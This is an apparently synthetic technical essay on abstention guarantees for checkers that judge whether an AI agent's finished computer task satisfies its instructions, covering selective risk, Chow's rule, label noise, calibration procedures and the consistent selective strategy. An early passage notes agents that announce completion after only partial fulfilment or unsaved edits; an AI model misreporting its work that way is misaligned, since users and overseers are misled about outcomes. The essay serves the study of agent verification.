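# Abstention guarantees for agents judging whether an outcome satisfies their instructions

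## Accept, reject or ask: the decision and how it is scored

Selective prediction is the study of classifiers that may decline to answer. A selective classifier labels some cases and hands the rest to a person, or to a slower and more expensive method, so that the labels it does give are more often right. Chow published on the idea in 1957 and 1970, and medical diagnosis is a common application. AI agents are a new one. These programs carry out tasks on a computer from written instructions, and somebody has to decide whether they have done the task.

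Suppose a user tells an agent to correct the sales figures in a report and save it. The agent edits the document, the screen shows the new figures, and the agent announces that it has finished, but the file on disk may still hold the old ones. In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) list the ways this happens: edits stay unsaved, an operation fails without a visible warning, or the agent reports completion after fulfilling only part of the instruction. A checker can settle many such cases by opening the file, and it should do so before asking anyone. But if the agent saved the corrected report under a new name and left the original unchanged, the checker can't tell from the files whether the user got what they wanted.

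A goal judgment is a decision about whether an outcome satisfies an instruction. It has three possible answers: accept (the outcome satisfies the instruction), reject (it does not) and defer (a person decides). Abstaining means the same as deferring. Sun and colleagues' checker can give all three answers when it has access to the machine, and it abstains when the evidence it has gathered does not settle a requirement. Its results are reported as two figures that mean little separately: the share of cases it decided, and how often it agreed with the benchmark's own evaluator on those cases. These were 82% and 95.1% on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, and 78% and 88.7% on the desktop benchmark OSWorld.

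### The selective classifier

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) gives the usual definition of a selective classifier as a pair of functions (f, g). For a goal judgment, the input x consists of the instruction and the checker's evidence about the outcome, such as the contents of the file. The function f is an ordinary classifier, and f(x) is its verdict, satisfied or not satisfied. In the simplest version, the selection function g determines whether the checker gives that verdict (g(x) = 1) or defers (g(x) = 0). El-Yaniv and Wiener also allow values in between, in which case the checker gives the verdict with probability g(x).

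In practice, g usually comes from a confidence score, a number that ranks judgments by how likely they are to be right. The checker answers when the score reaches a threshold and defers otherwise.

Two quantities describe how the pair performs. Coverage is the share of cases decided without deferral:

φ(f, g) = E[g(x)]

Selective risk is the error rate among the cases decided:

R(f, g) = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / φ(f, g)

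Here y is the true label, ℓ is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one, and E is the average over P, the distribution of cases the checker is given. The numerator is the share of all cases that the checker decides and gets wrong, and dividing it by coverage gives the error rate among decided cases. Since P is unknown, both quantities have to be estimated from counts over cases that people have labelled.

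### One thousand finished tasks

Suppose an agent finished 1,000 tasks, and a checker accepted 560, rejected 240 and deferred 200. People then determined whether each of the 1,000 outcomes satisfied its instructions.

| Checker's answer | Instruction satisfied | Not satisfied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 540 | 20 | 560 |
| Reject | 4 | 236 | 240 |
| Defer | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The checker decided 800 of the 1,000 cases, so coverage is 80%. It made 24 errors on those 800, so selective risk is 3%. That figure combines false rejections and false acceptances, which have very different consequences. After a false rejection the agent repeats work that was already fine, while after a false acceptance the user sends out a report with the wrong figures in it.

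The checker wrongly accepted 20 outcomes, which is 3.6% of its 560 acceptances and 7.8% of the 256 failed outcomes it decided. Both figures are called "false acceptance rates", so the term is ambiguous without the denominator. Sun and colleagues use a third version. They count an abstention as a "fail" verdict when they compute their false-positive rate, so failed outcomes sent to a person count as caught. For the table above, this gives 20/356, or 5.6%.

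An operator who uses accepted outcomes without looking at them should care most about the 3.6%, the chance that an accepted outcome is bad. This rate depends on the agent as much as on the checker. Suppose a harder batch of tasks doubles the number of failed outcomes among the 800 decided cases, from 256 to 512, while the checker remains just as good at telling successes from failures. It still accepts 7.8% of the failures, which is now 40 false acceptances among about 326, so the rate rises from 3.6% to 12%. Selective risk rises only from 3% to 5.3%. The operator should therefore limit the false acceptance rate over acceptances, though the rate over failed outcomes is better for comparing checkers. To get the rate over acceptances from the formulas above, let g(x) be 1 only where the checker accepts, and R becomes that rate.

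Someone who answers for the whole workload may prefer to measure generalized risk, the share of all cases that the system both decides and gets wrong. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from selective risk. In the example, generalized risk is 24/1,000, or 2.4%. Selective risk suits a patient who already has a machine's diagnosis and wants to know how far to trust it. Generalized risk gives the expected number of silent failures per thousand incoming cases, before anyone knows which ones the system will defer. It falls as more cases go to people, even if the checker's judgment is no better, so it can make a checker that defers too often look good.

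None of these figures counts deferred cases as correct decisions by the checker. *VeriCUA*'s overall accuracy partly does, because it counts an abstention on a failed task as a correct "fail". Medical work tends to be stricter. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) sends deferred images to a separate radiologist pathway and does not count them as diagnosed or as correctly classified. That convention seems right for agents too, because somebody still has to judge the deferred cases.

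### What a question is worth

If the operator can assign a loss to errors and to questions, those losses determine how sure the checker should be before it answers. Suppose an error has a loss of 20 and asking a person has a loss of 1, and let p be the probability that the checker's verdict on this case is right. Answering has an expected loss of 20 × (1 − p), so asking is better whenever 20 × (1 − p) > 1, that is, whenever p is below 0.95.

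This is Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970). In general, the threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the penalty for asking to the penalty for an error. With only two possible verdicts, the more likely one always has a probability of at least one half, so a checker should never ask if the penalty for asking is more than half the penalty for an error.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes the same rule in terms of q, the probability that the outcome satisfies the instruction. If an error has a cost of 1 and a question has a cost of c = 0.05, the checker accepts when q is above 0.95, rejects when q is below 0.05, and asks in between. It only needs to know which of these three intervals q falls in, not the exact value of q.

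Equal losses for both errors are a poor fit for the saved report. Suppose a false acceptance still has a loss of 20, but a false rejection has a loss of only 5, since the agent merely does the job again. Accepting still requires q above 0.95, but rejecting is now better than asking when 5q < 1, or q below 0.2. The range in which the checker asks shrinks at the lower end, so an outcome with q = 0.1 goes back to the agent without anyone being asked. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) makes the general point that unequal losses for the two errors lead to different thresholds for the two classes.

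On the 1,000 tasks, with a penalty of 20 for either kind of error and 1 for each question, the checker's 24 errors add 480 and its 200 questions add 200, for a total of 680. Suppose it had been forced to answer the 200 deferred cases and had got 36 of them wrong. It would then have made 60 errors, for a total of 1,200. Asking gives a lower total than answering as long as more than 10 of the 200 forced answers would have been wrong.

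*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes the same threshold for testing language models. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if more than t confident, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a mistake. At t = 0.95 the penalty is 19. Subtracting one point from every score gives 0 for right, −1 for asking and −20 for wrong, which is the cost table above. Under ordinary right-or-wrong grading, which gives no credit for abstaining, abstaining is never the best response, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten benchmarks in the paper's survey graded this way, including SWE-bench, which tests whether a model's software patch works. Tuning a language model to do well on such tests does not reward it for learning when to defer, and people now use models tuned this way as checkers.

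### Fixing the risk, or fixing the coverage

Chow's rule requires a numerical penalty for errors, and often none is available. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difficulty of setting penalties with a car's autopilot that can hand control to the driver. Two other formulations don't need penalties. One sets the largest selective risk the operator will tolerate and then maximizes the number of cases decided, which suits an operator with an error limit to meet. The other sets the smallest acceptable coverage and then minimizes selective risk, which suits an operator whose staff can review only 200 of every 1,000 cases.

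In *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) proved that all three problems have solutions of the same form. The conditional risk r(x) is the probability that the verdict on case x is wrong. Under the best strategy, the agent decides cases where r(x) is below a threshold, defers those where it is above, and may choose at random when it is exactly at the threshold. Only the threshold differs between the problems, so a system built for one can be adapted to another by changing that number.

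Under Chow's rule with the costs above, the checker defers every case with more than a 5% chance of error. Under a 3% cap on selective risk, the threshold is 3% plus some nonnegative amount b, because the cap applies to the average risk and low-risk cases can offset high-risk ones. Suppose that 700 of the 800 decided tasks each carried a 2% risk of error and the other 100 each carried 10%. The expected number of errors would be 14 + 10 = 24, which is exactly 3% of 800, so the cap would be met. But each of the 100 riskier tasks would have an expected error cost of 2, compared with a cost of 1 for asking a question. Deferring them too would cut the expected total cost from 680 to 580.

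Adding easy tasks also weakens a cap of this kind. If the batch gained 1,000 trivial tasks, all of which the checker judged correctly, the checker could decide every case, including the 200 it used to defer, and its 60 errors in 2,000 would still come to 3%, even though it had become no better at the difficult cases. An operator should set a separate risk cap for kinds of task that differ much in difficulty, or at least check the resulting threshold as well as the average error rate.

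In exchange, the formulations that cap risk or set a floor on coverage only require the confidence score to rank cases correctly, whereas applying Chow's rule directly requires a probability, so that a score of 0.95 means 95% of such verdicts are right. With a correct ranking, one can find the threshold by going down the ranked list on labelled cases. Franc and colleagues call any score that ranks cases by r(x) a proper uncertainty score, and show that it carries all the information the best strategy needs.

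### Reading a risk-coverage curve

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves. If the N labelled cases are ranked from most to least confident, the curve's height at coverage k/N is the error rate among the first k cases. The right-hand end, at full coverage, is the classifier's error rate when it cannot defer. With a useful confidence score, the error rate falls as coverage decreases.

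Geifman and El-Yaniv report points on such a curve for a neural network that sorts the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten classes. The first two columns below are theirs. The third, calculated from them by subtraction, is the error rate among the images that the network classifies at that row's coverage but would defer at the coverage one row up.

| Coverage | Selective risk | Error rate among the newly decided |
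|---|---|---|
| 78.6% | 0.9% | – |
| 84.7% | 1.5% | 9% |
| 89.7% | 2.6% | 22% |
| 93.2% | 3.8% | 34% |
| 96.0% | 4.9% | 40% |

Going from 78.6% to 89.7% coverage adds less than two points of selective risk, but more than one in five of the extra verdicts in the second of those two steps were wrong. Selective risk, the height of the curve, is an average over every case decided so far, whereas the person choosing a threshold needs to know the error rate among the last cases added.

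A risk-coverage curve depends on both the classifier and the score used to rank its predictions. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores for the same task on ImageNet, a larger image collection. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% when they ranked predictions by the network's largest output value, and more than 20% when they ranked them by how much the output varied as they randomly switched off parts of the network.

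Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far a classifier's curve is from that of a perfect ordering, which puts every wrong verdict at the bottom of the list. The checker in the running example would make 60 errors in 1,000 at full coverage, so a perfect ordering would give zero risk up to 94% coverage. The actual checker has 3% risk at 80% coverage, so its gap there is three percentage points. Rabanser and Papernot bound the gap by the sum of five terms: uncertainty about the label that remains even given all the evidence, a classifier too weak for the task, errors in the ranking, sampling noise in the estimate, and a remainder for such things as changed conditions. Rescaling the scores into calibrated probabilities does little to reduce the gap because it seldom changes the order, but it does make Chow's rule usable.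 The first term may well be large for goal judgments, since two careful people can disagree about whether a vaguely worded instruction was met, and no ranking of the evidence removes that disagreement.

Papers often summarize the curve by the area under it. Traub and colleagues object that this gives too much weight to confident mistakes. With 1,000 cases, an error at the top of the ranking adds about three times as much to the area as an error in hundredth place, because it raises the error rate among the top k cases for every small k. With generalized risk, the ratio is 1.1. They found that switching to generalized risk changed the order of the methods on five of six data sets. The area is of little use to someone deploying a single checker, since the checker will run at one threshold. A more practical summary is the coverage available at a stated target risk, as used in *When should we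 trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra.

### What a guarantee states

The 3% in the example is a count on one sample, and another 1,000 tasks would have given a different count. A guarantee has to allow for that. Geifman and El-Yaniv write it as

Pr{R(f, g) > r*} < δ

where r* is the error limit and δ a small number chosen in advance. The probability is over the calibration set, the human-labelled cases, kept out of training, that serve to set the deferral rule. Imagine many operators, each drawing their own calibration set from the same source and following the same procedure. Fewer than a fraction δ of them would end up with a rule whose true selective risk exceeds r*. The operator has drawn only one set and cannot tell whether it was an unlucky one. Nor does the statement cover any single verdict, as the 100 tasks with a 10% risk have already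 shown.

If the operator fixed the threshold before anyone labelled the 1,000 tasks, the counts support a guarantee directly. At δ = 0.05, 24 errors in 800 independent cases are compatible with a true selective risk of up to about 4.2%. The limit for false acceptances is about 5.2% as a share of acceptances and about 11% as a share of decided failures, which is higher because there were only 256 decided failures. If the operator chose the threshold using the same cases, the guarantee needs a further correction.

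Geifman and El-Yaniv assume that cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every case, old or new, is drawn separately from the same distribution P. Some other methods, notably conformal prediction, need only exchangeability. Cases Z₁, …, Zₙ are exchangeable if reordering them in any way leaves their joint distribution unchanged. I.i.d. cases are always exchangeable, but the converse is false. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) explains that averaging several distributions under which cases are independent preserves exchangeability but usually destroys independence.

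Suppose an IT department tosses a coin and installs either the old or the new word processor on every machine for the whole year. One failed save makes another more likely, so the cases are dependent, but they are still exchangeable because their order doesn't matter. If the department instead installs the new version the day after people finish labelling the calibration set, the order does matter and the guarantee no longer applies. An operator can sometimes secure exchangeability by sampling at random without replacement. Labelling a random 1,000 of last month's 50,000 finished tasks gives a calibration set exchangeable with the other 49,000, but does not make it exchangeable with next month's tasks.

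A checker that defers every case never makes an error, so it meets any limit on r* for any δ. El-Yaniv and Wiener note this trivial solution, and in their framework a positive result consists of an upper bound on risk and a lower bound on coverage that hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. A checker that defers nearly everything also leaves too few decided cases to estimate its error rate well. At δ = 0.05, ten verdicts without a mistake support a limit no lower than 26%, and certifying 3% takes 99. Geifman and El-Yaniv's best-known result is an example of a complete guarantee. On ImageNet, counting a verdict as right if the true class is among the network's five best guesses, they guaranteed an error rate of 2% with probability 99.9%, at a coverage of almost 60%. At that coverage, people would have to look at about four images in ten.

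## Establishing what counts as satisfied, and which cases are borderline

Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2% limit applies to how often the network disagrees with ImageNet's labels. An operator who wants a similar limit for goal judgments first has to decide where the label y comes from. It could be the verdict of the user who gave the instruction, the majority vote of several annotators, or the output of a test script that inspects the machine afterwards.

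These sources can disagree about a single outcome, so what a selective risk of 3% means depends on which source it is measured against. For example, the user whose agent saved the corrected report under a new name may be happy with that, or may have a spreadsheet that still reads the old file. Two out of three annotators might accept the result, while a script that opens the original file will record a failure.

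A workable definition is that an outcome satisfies the instructions if the user would say so after seeing all the relevant evidence. The user's verdict seems the right target because the user has to live with the outcome. The evidence matters because a user who hasn't opened the file will be content with a report that was never saved. Annotators and scripts estimate the user's informed verdict with less effort, and the operator needs to know how often they get it wrong.

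### Three kinds of borderline case

Sometimes an outcome is hard to judge because evidence is missing, as when the screen shows the new figures but nobody has checked the file on disk. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Reward Modeling* that the decisive evidence for some tasks lies in file changes, application settings or background processes, and that even people find such tasks hard to judge from screenshots. More evidence settles these cases, but adding annotators doesn't help because everyone looking at the same screenshot lacks the same fact. Asking the user mostly means that the user has to open the file instead.

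Sometimes the facts are clear but the instruction leaves the answer open. Suppose an agent told to put a sandwich in the room brings a toxic one. Asking the user will reveal whether "a sandwich" meant one that somebody could eat, but further tests on the sandwich won't. Extra labels can show what most people would have meant, which is often enough, and here nearly everyone would give the same answer. *Are We Asking the Right Questions?* (Gomm, Wolff and Hulsebos, 2025) makes a similar distinction for questions about tables of data, separating queries that a system can resolve by reasonable inference, including some ambiguous ones, from queries that it cannot.

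Informed people sometimes disagree about whether an outcome satisfies an instruction. For example, a user may ask for a clearer summary, and two careful readers who know exactly what the user wanted may give opposite verdicts on the agent's rewrite. More evidence won't resolve this disagreement, and collecting more labels only shows how opinion is split. Asking the user settles the case if that user's verdict is the label, but not if the summary is for a whole department.

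A low confidence score doesn't distinguish between reducible uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, and irreducible uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the event itself. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) surveys this standard division. For a goal judgment, the division depends on what the checker may look at. Whether the agent saved the file is irreducibly uncertain for a checker that sees only screenshots, but easy to determine for one that can read the disk.

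### Inductive ambiguity and the tank parable

Operators often convey what they want through labelled examples, but examples are ambiguous too. A reading is a candidate rule for what satisfies the instruction. If every sandwich in the examples was edible, the readings "a sandwich" and "an edible sandwich" both fit all the examples.

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call the task of noticing this "inductive ambiguity identification". They illustrate it with a well-known parable in which the US army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it does suspiciously well. All the Soviet tanks were photographed on a sunny day and all the American ones on a cloudy day, so the network has learned to sort pictures by brightness.

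The details vary between versions of the story. In *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), the classifier looks for tanks hidden in woods, and the sunny pictures are the ones without tanks. Both papers cite the same 1992 source. Taylor and colleagues also repeat a first-hand story from the researcher Tom Dietterich. His laboratory prepared microscope slides of different bugs on different days, and a classifier learned to tell the bugs apart by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

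A good classifier, in their account, would recognize that its training set has no Soviet tanks on cloudy days, and would ask. The research problem is to find robust ways of detecting such gaps automatically and "querying the user only when necessary". Taylor and colleagues found existing methods wanting:

- A Bayesian classifier can become unsure about a cloudy Soviet tank, but only if its model already includes a variable for whether brightness matters.
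- Active learning keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and requests labels that eliminate some of them, such as a label for an American tank in sunshine. Its guarantees usually assume a very simple set of hypotheses, or new cases from the same distribution as the old.
- Conformal prediction needs exchangeability, and its typical 95% is too weak where a single error could be disastrous.

They most favoured KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, in which the system defers whenever the remaining hypotheses significantly disagree, though this also requires a correct hypothesis in the set. Their standard was zero significant mistakes after some initial period, which is stricter than most office work needs.

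The tank classifier in the parable would have qualified for a certified error rate. In Soares's version, it does extremely well on photographs held out from training and fails only on new ones. A calibration set drawn from those same two days would have supported a very low error limit, and the confidence scores would have looked excellent.

### Which ambiguities deserve a question

A system can ask its user many questions and still miss the important one. *inductive ambiguity*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, describes the tank classifier showing its user images of random pixels of medium brightness. The user, who has no idea what is going on, labels them all "not tanks". The classifier then infers that only quite sunny pictures count as tanks, which gives it a more precise boundary for the wrong concept.

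The entry suggests that the system should notice when more than one concept could explain the examples, then describe the candidates or generate pictures that fit some candidates but not others. To find a second concept, the system might block the one it has already learned and see whether it can learn another. It might also look for features that the positive examples share but the current concept doesn't include.

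Soares raises the opposite worry, that a system might ask too many irrelevant questions. Any set of examples leaves countless distinctions untested, so the system might spend its first week asking about wind patterns and its second about elevation. The programmers might lose interest long before it asks whether the happy-looking figures in its examples need to have brains. An agent that edits reports could likewise ask whether the user cares which minute it saved the file.

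A commenter on the Arbital entry argues that a moderately sophisticated system could predict what people would say about two competing classifications, so the difficulty is getting it to respect their preferences about when to ask. A reply objects that a system still learning what a "user" is, or what a user wants, can't rely on having solved that problem. The first view seems to fit today's checkers better, because language models learn from human text, which contains a great deal about what people care about. They are therefore unlikely to ask about details that don't matter to people, such as the wind.

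Chow's rule gives a rough test for when to ask. Let r be the probability that the user cares about a distinction and would reject the outcome because of it. With the earlier losses of 20 for a false acceptance and 1 for a question, asking has a lower expected loss than accepting when r is above 5%. A changed file name may well exceed that threshold, but the minute at which the file was saved will not.

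Expected losses add up when the same issue recurs across tasks. If r is only 1% but the issue comes up in 50 tasks, accepting all of them has an expected loss of 50 × 20 × 0.01 = 10, and one question could resolve all 50. But the test depends on an accurate estimate of r, so a checker that wrongly puts r near zero for toxic sandwiches will accept them without asking.

### How often task labels are wrong

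Most benchmarks for computer tasks take their labels from scripts. Cui and colleagues audited the scripts of OSWorld-Verified, a revised release of the OSWorld desktop benchmark. An agent attempted 361 tasks, and the scripts passed 55.9% of the attempts, or about 202. A manual review of every pass found no mistakes. Two researchers in the field then reviewed the failures. One judged 37 of them to be successes and the other judged 35, and they agreed on 34. The script's verdict stood where they disagreed, so the audit counted 34 mislabelled outcomes, about 9% of all attempts and about a fifth of the recorded failures.

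Some of these errors were oversights. One task asked the agent to name a photograph after the mountain in it, and the script rejected "Mount Huashan.jpg" because its list of permitted names included "Huashan Mountain.jpg" and "Mount Hua.jpg" but not that combination. Another script failed an agent for changing the browser's language by typing commands instead of using the menus. In a third, ambiguous case, the instruction asked for a new column in a table that occupied columns A and B. The agent put it in D, but the script checked only C.

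Under the scripts' labels, 20.8% of the acceptances by Cui and colleagues' own checker were false. Correcting the labels reduced this to 6.0%, although the checker's verdicts and the outcomes it judged were unchanged.

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks. They judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong, with a 95% interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. In 10.7% of cases the agent had succeeded, and in 4.7% the task was broken, such as one that asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine with no battery. Another 3.3% of cases remained unclear. The audit covered no recorded successes, so it does not measure the rate of false passes.

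The human labels were also noisy. Two groups of people separately reviewed 104 of the cases, including every one on which two language-model judges had disagreed. The groups gave the same verdict 85.6% of the time, a kappa of 0.59 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One group thought 20.2% of the benchmark's verdicts on these cases were wrong, and the other thought 13.5% were. The cases were deliberately chosen to be hard, so agreement on ordinary cases is probably higher. The two language models also changed 12 and 13 of their 150 verdicts when they judged without the screenshots.

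Judging scripts written by language models wrongly pass some outcomes and wrongly fail others. *SCALECUA* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generated thousands of computer tasks, each with its own judging script, and had experts check 160 outcomes, ten from each of 16 applications or task groups. The scripts agreed with the experts on 82.5% of the outcomes, wrongly passing 11 and wrongly failing 17. By the published counts, the 11 wrong passes were about 10% of the 111 outcomes the scripts passed, and about a quarter of the 43 the experts judged to be failures.

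In *ANCHOR*, Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a language model as the verifier. Annotators who couldn't see its verdicts agreed with it on 87 of 100 outcomes (95% interval 79.0% to 92.2%), and most of the 13 disagreements were minor borderline cases. Wei and colleagues drew the sample after verification, and if the verifier had passed all 100 outcomes, all 13 disagreements were false acceptances. Borderline cases occurred even though the instructions were unusually favourable to the agent, because a model wrote the final task descriptions after seeing what the agent had done.

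### What a limit means when the labels are wrong

Suppose an operator certifies that a checker errs on at most 1% of the cases it decides, and 5% of the labels on those cases are wrong. The certificate covers agreement with the labels. Let m be the rate at which the checker disagrees with the labels, η the rate at which the labels are wrong, and e the checker's true error rate, all taken over decided cases. With two possible verdicts,

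|m − η| ≤ e ≤ m + η

The upper bound holds because, whenever the checker is wrong, either it disagrees with a correct label or the label is wrong too. With m = 1% and η = 5%, the true error rate is between 4% and 6%. On 800 decided cases, there would be 40 wrong labels and at most 8 disagreements, so the checker must have agreed with at least 32 of the wrong labels. A checker that was always right would disagree with all 40, so it would have a measured error rate of 5% and fail the test.

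If the checker's errors were independent of the labels' errors, m would be at least 5% for any checker that is right more often than not. A measured 1% is therefore a sign that the checker has learned the labels' errors, which can easily happen when the same scripts produce both the training and calibration labels.

Deferral can reduce label noise among the decided cases. If 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong and the agent defers 200 cases, the share of wrong labels among the 800 decided cases can range from zero, when all 50 belong to deferred cases, to 6.25%, when none do. An operator should therefore measure label noise on the decided cases.

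The direction of label errors matters as much as their number. When the guarantee limits the share of acceptances that are false, the dangerous errors are outcomes wrongly labelled "satisfied". Cui and colleagues found none in OSWorld-Verified, so calibrating on those scripts would make a checker too cautious and reduce its coverage. Lv and colleagues' scripts are riskier to calibrate on. A checker that copied their verdicts exactly would appear to make no false acceptances, even though about 10% of its acceptances would be wrong.

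People can measure the noise and add it to the limit, but this takes a lot of work. If they carefully relabel 300 randomly chosen decided cases and find no wrong labels, they can be 95% confident that the noise is below 1%. Adding that to a 1% limit on disagreement, itself certified at 95%, gives a 2% limit that holds with probability at least 90%. If a checker with a fixed threshold made no mistakes on those 300 cases, the same careful labels would directly certify a 1% limit at 95%, so a few hundred careful labels are more useful for tight limits than thousands of less careful ones.

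Cases on which informed people disagree need a separate rule, because they may have no correct label. One cautious option is to count any verdict on such a case as an error, so the checker can avoid an error only by deferring. The resulting limit on errors holds whichever side one takes in the disputes, but the checker will decide fewer cases.

### Building the calibration set

Benchmarks are a poor source of borderline cases because their designers try to remove them. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long desktop tasks, checks whether its scoring is too harsh on acceptable solutions. If the range of valid outputs is too open to check, it tightens the instruction or drops the task. This is sensible for a benchmark, but users will still give agents vague instructions.

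Leaving borderline cases out of the calibration set can make a checker look much more accurate than it is. Suppose 8% of live cases are borderline, and a checker errs on 25% of those and 1% of the rest. Its error rate would be 1% on a calibration set without borderline cases, but 2.9% in use.

The following procedure keeps them in:

1. Before anyone labels a case, write down whose verdict counts and how to score a case on which people disagree.
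2. Draw finished tasks at random from the work the checker will actually face. Keep the user's original wording, and don't discard a task because its instruction is vague.
3. Save the files, settings and screenshots as the agent left them. Labellers should see all of this, even if the checker will see only part of it in use.
4. Have several people label each case independently, without seeing the checker's verdict. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for automatic judges of computer tasks, offers a good model. Three annotators judged each outcome and wrote down their reasons, and experienced reviewers settled the disagreements. The labelling and review took about 800 hours.
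5. Let labellers answer "the evidence is missing" or "the instruction leaves this open". Somebody should then look for the missing evidence, or put the question to the person who wrote the instruction. Record the type of difficulty and keep the case in the set.
6. If the random sample has too few borderline cases to study, collect extra ones separately and use them to improve the checker. Set and certify the threshold on the random sample alone, since the extra cases would distort the proportions.
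7. Give a random portion of the decided cases to new labellers, and report how often their verdicts differ from the first ones alongside the certified limit.

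## Deferring wherever plausible readings of the goal disagree

Even a carefully labelled set of finished tasks is usually consistent with more than one reading of an instruction. A checker could apply the most likely reading to every outcome, or it could keep all the readings, give a verdict where they agree and refer everything else to a person. El-Yaniv and Wiener call the second policy the consistent selective strategy (CSS). A checker that follows CSS never gives a wrong verdict if the correct reading is among the candidates.

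### The consistent selective strategy

The strategy works as follows:

1. List the candidate readings. Call the list H.
2. Strike out every reading that contradicts a label. The survivors form the version space.
3. Apply every surviving reading to each new outcome. Accept if they all accept, reject if they all reject, and defer otherwise. The outcomes on which the survivors differ make up the disagreement region.

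Suppose a user tells an agent to tidy a folder that contains some duplicate files, and somebody lists five readings of "tidy this folder":

- A: no loose files remain.
- B: no loose files remain, and the agent deleted nothing.
- C: no loose files remain, and the agent deleted nothing except exact duplicates.
- D: no loose files remain, and the agent deleted all the exact duplicates and nothing else.
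- E: no loose files remain, and the agent deleted nothing and renamed nothing.

| What the agent did | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted every file into subfolders | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Sorted every file and deleted an old draft | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Sorted every file and deleted the duplicates | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Sorted every file and renamed them by date | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
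| Sorted half the files | no | no | no | no | no |

The user accepts the first result, which eliminates D, and rejects the second, which eliminates A. That leaves B, C and E. The checker can now reject a half-sorted folder and accept plain sorting without asking. It defers if the agent deleted the duplicates, which only C allows, or renamed the files, which E forbids. If the user then approves of deleting duplicates, only C remains and the checker can accept the renamed files too. If the user disapproves, B and E remain, so the checker still has to ask about renaming.

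CSS never errs in the realizable case. The true rule is on the list, and correct labels never contradict it, so it always survives. Wherever the surviving rules all agree, their verdict is therefore the true rule's verdict.

No rule that is certain to avoid errors can decide more cases than CSS. Suppose another rule gives a verdict on an outcome x that CSS defers. Two surviving readings disagree about x, so the verdict contradicts one of them. That reading fits every label, so it could be the true one, in which case the verdict is wrong. El-Yaniv and Wiener complete the argument by constructing a distribution in which that reading is true, x occurs with a small probability, and the same labelled cases can occur.

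But certainty requires extra questions. Suppose E has a probability of only 2%, and B and C share the rest. With the earlier losses of 20 for an error and 1 for a question, accepting the renamed files has an expected loss of 0.4, so Chow's rule would accept them, while CSS would ask. An operator with a usable confidence score can combine the two rules by consulting the score only inside the disagreement region, which avoids wasting questions on unanimous verdicts. El-Yaniv and Wiener improved a common deferral rule for linear classifiers this way.

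### How many cases the checker decides

For a finite list of readings, El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n labelled cases,

φ ≥ 1 − (1/n)(|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ))

Here φ is coverage and |H| is the number of readings on the original list. If there are fewer possible outcomes than readings, the number of outcomes replaces |H|. With 20 readings, 1,000 labels and δ = 0.05, the expression in the last bracket is 13.9 + 3.0 = 16.9, so the checker decides at least 98.3% of cases and gets all of them right. The coverage figure holds only if new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, but the checker's decisions are correct even if they don't.

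To derive the bound, take any group of readings that disagree among themselves on more than a share ε of cases. The whole group survives only if none of the n labelled cases falls where its members disagree, which has probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ < e^(−nε). There are at most 2^|H| groups, so the probability that at least one such group survives is at most 2^|H| · e^(−nε). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

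The bound grows linearly with |H| because the proof counts groups of readings. If a checker instead picks one surviving reading and always answers, its error rate is at most (ln |H| + ln(1/δ))/n, which grows only logarithmically with |H|. The table compares the two bounds for 1,000 labels and δ = 0.05.

| Readings on the list | Error rate if the checker always answers, at most | Coverage of CSS, at least |
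|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.6% | 98.3% |
| 200 | 0.8% | 85.8% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 30.4% |
| 2,000 | 1.1% | 0% |

Each surviving reading may be wrong about only a small share of cases, but those cases can differ from one reading to the next, and CSS has to defer on all of them. The number of possible readings also grows quickly. Twenty details, each of which may or may not matter to the user, produce about a million readings, and the bound then requires 1.45 million labels to guarantee coverage of one half.

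In the worst case this growth is unavoidable. El-Yaniv and Wiener constructed an example in which each reading accepts a different, rare outcome and rejects all others, so labelling an outcome that the correct reading rejects eliminates at most one reading. The deferred share there also grows in proportion to |H|, with a constant about one fifth as large.

Other lists are far less demanding. Suppose the readings differ only in how old a file must be before tidying includes archiving it, with 1,000 candidate age limits. The readings that fit the user's labels then disagree only about ages between the oldest file the user has allowed to stay and the youngest the user wanted archived. After 1,000 random labels, there is a 95% probability that less than 0.5% of cases fall in that gap, although the general bound guarantees a coverage of only 30.4%.

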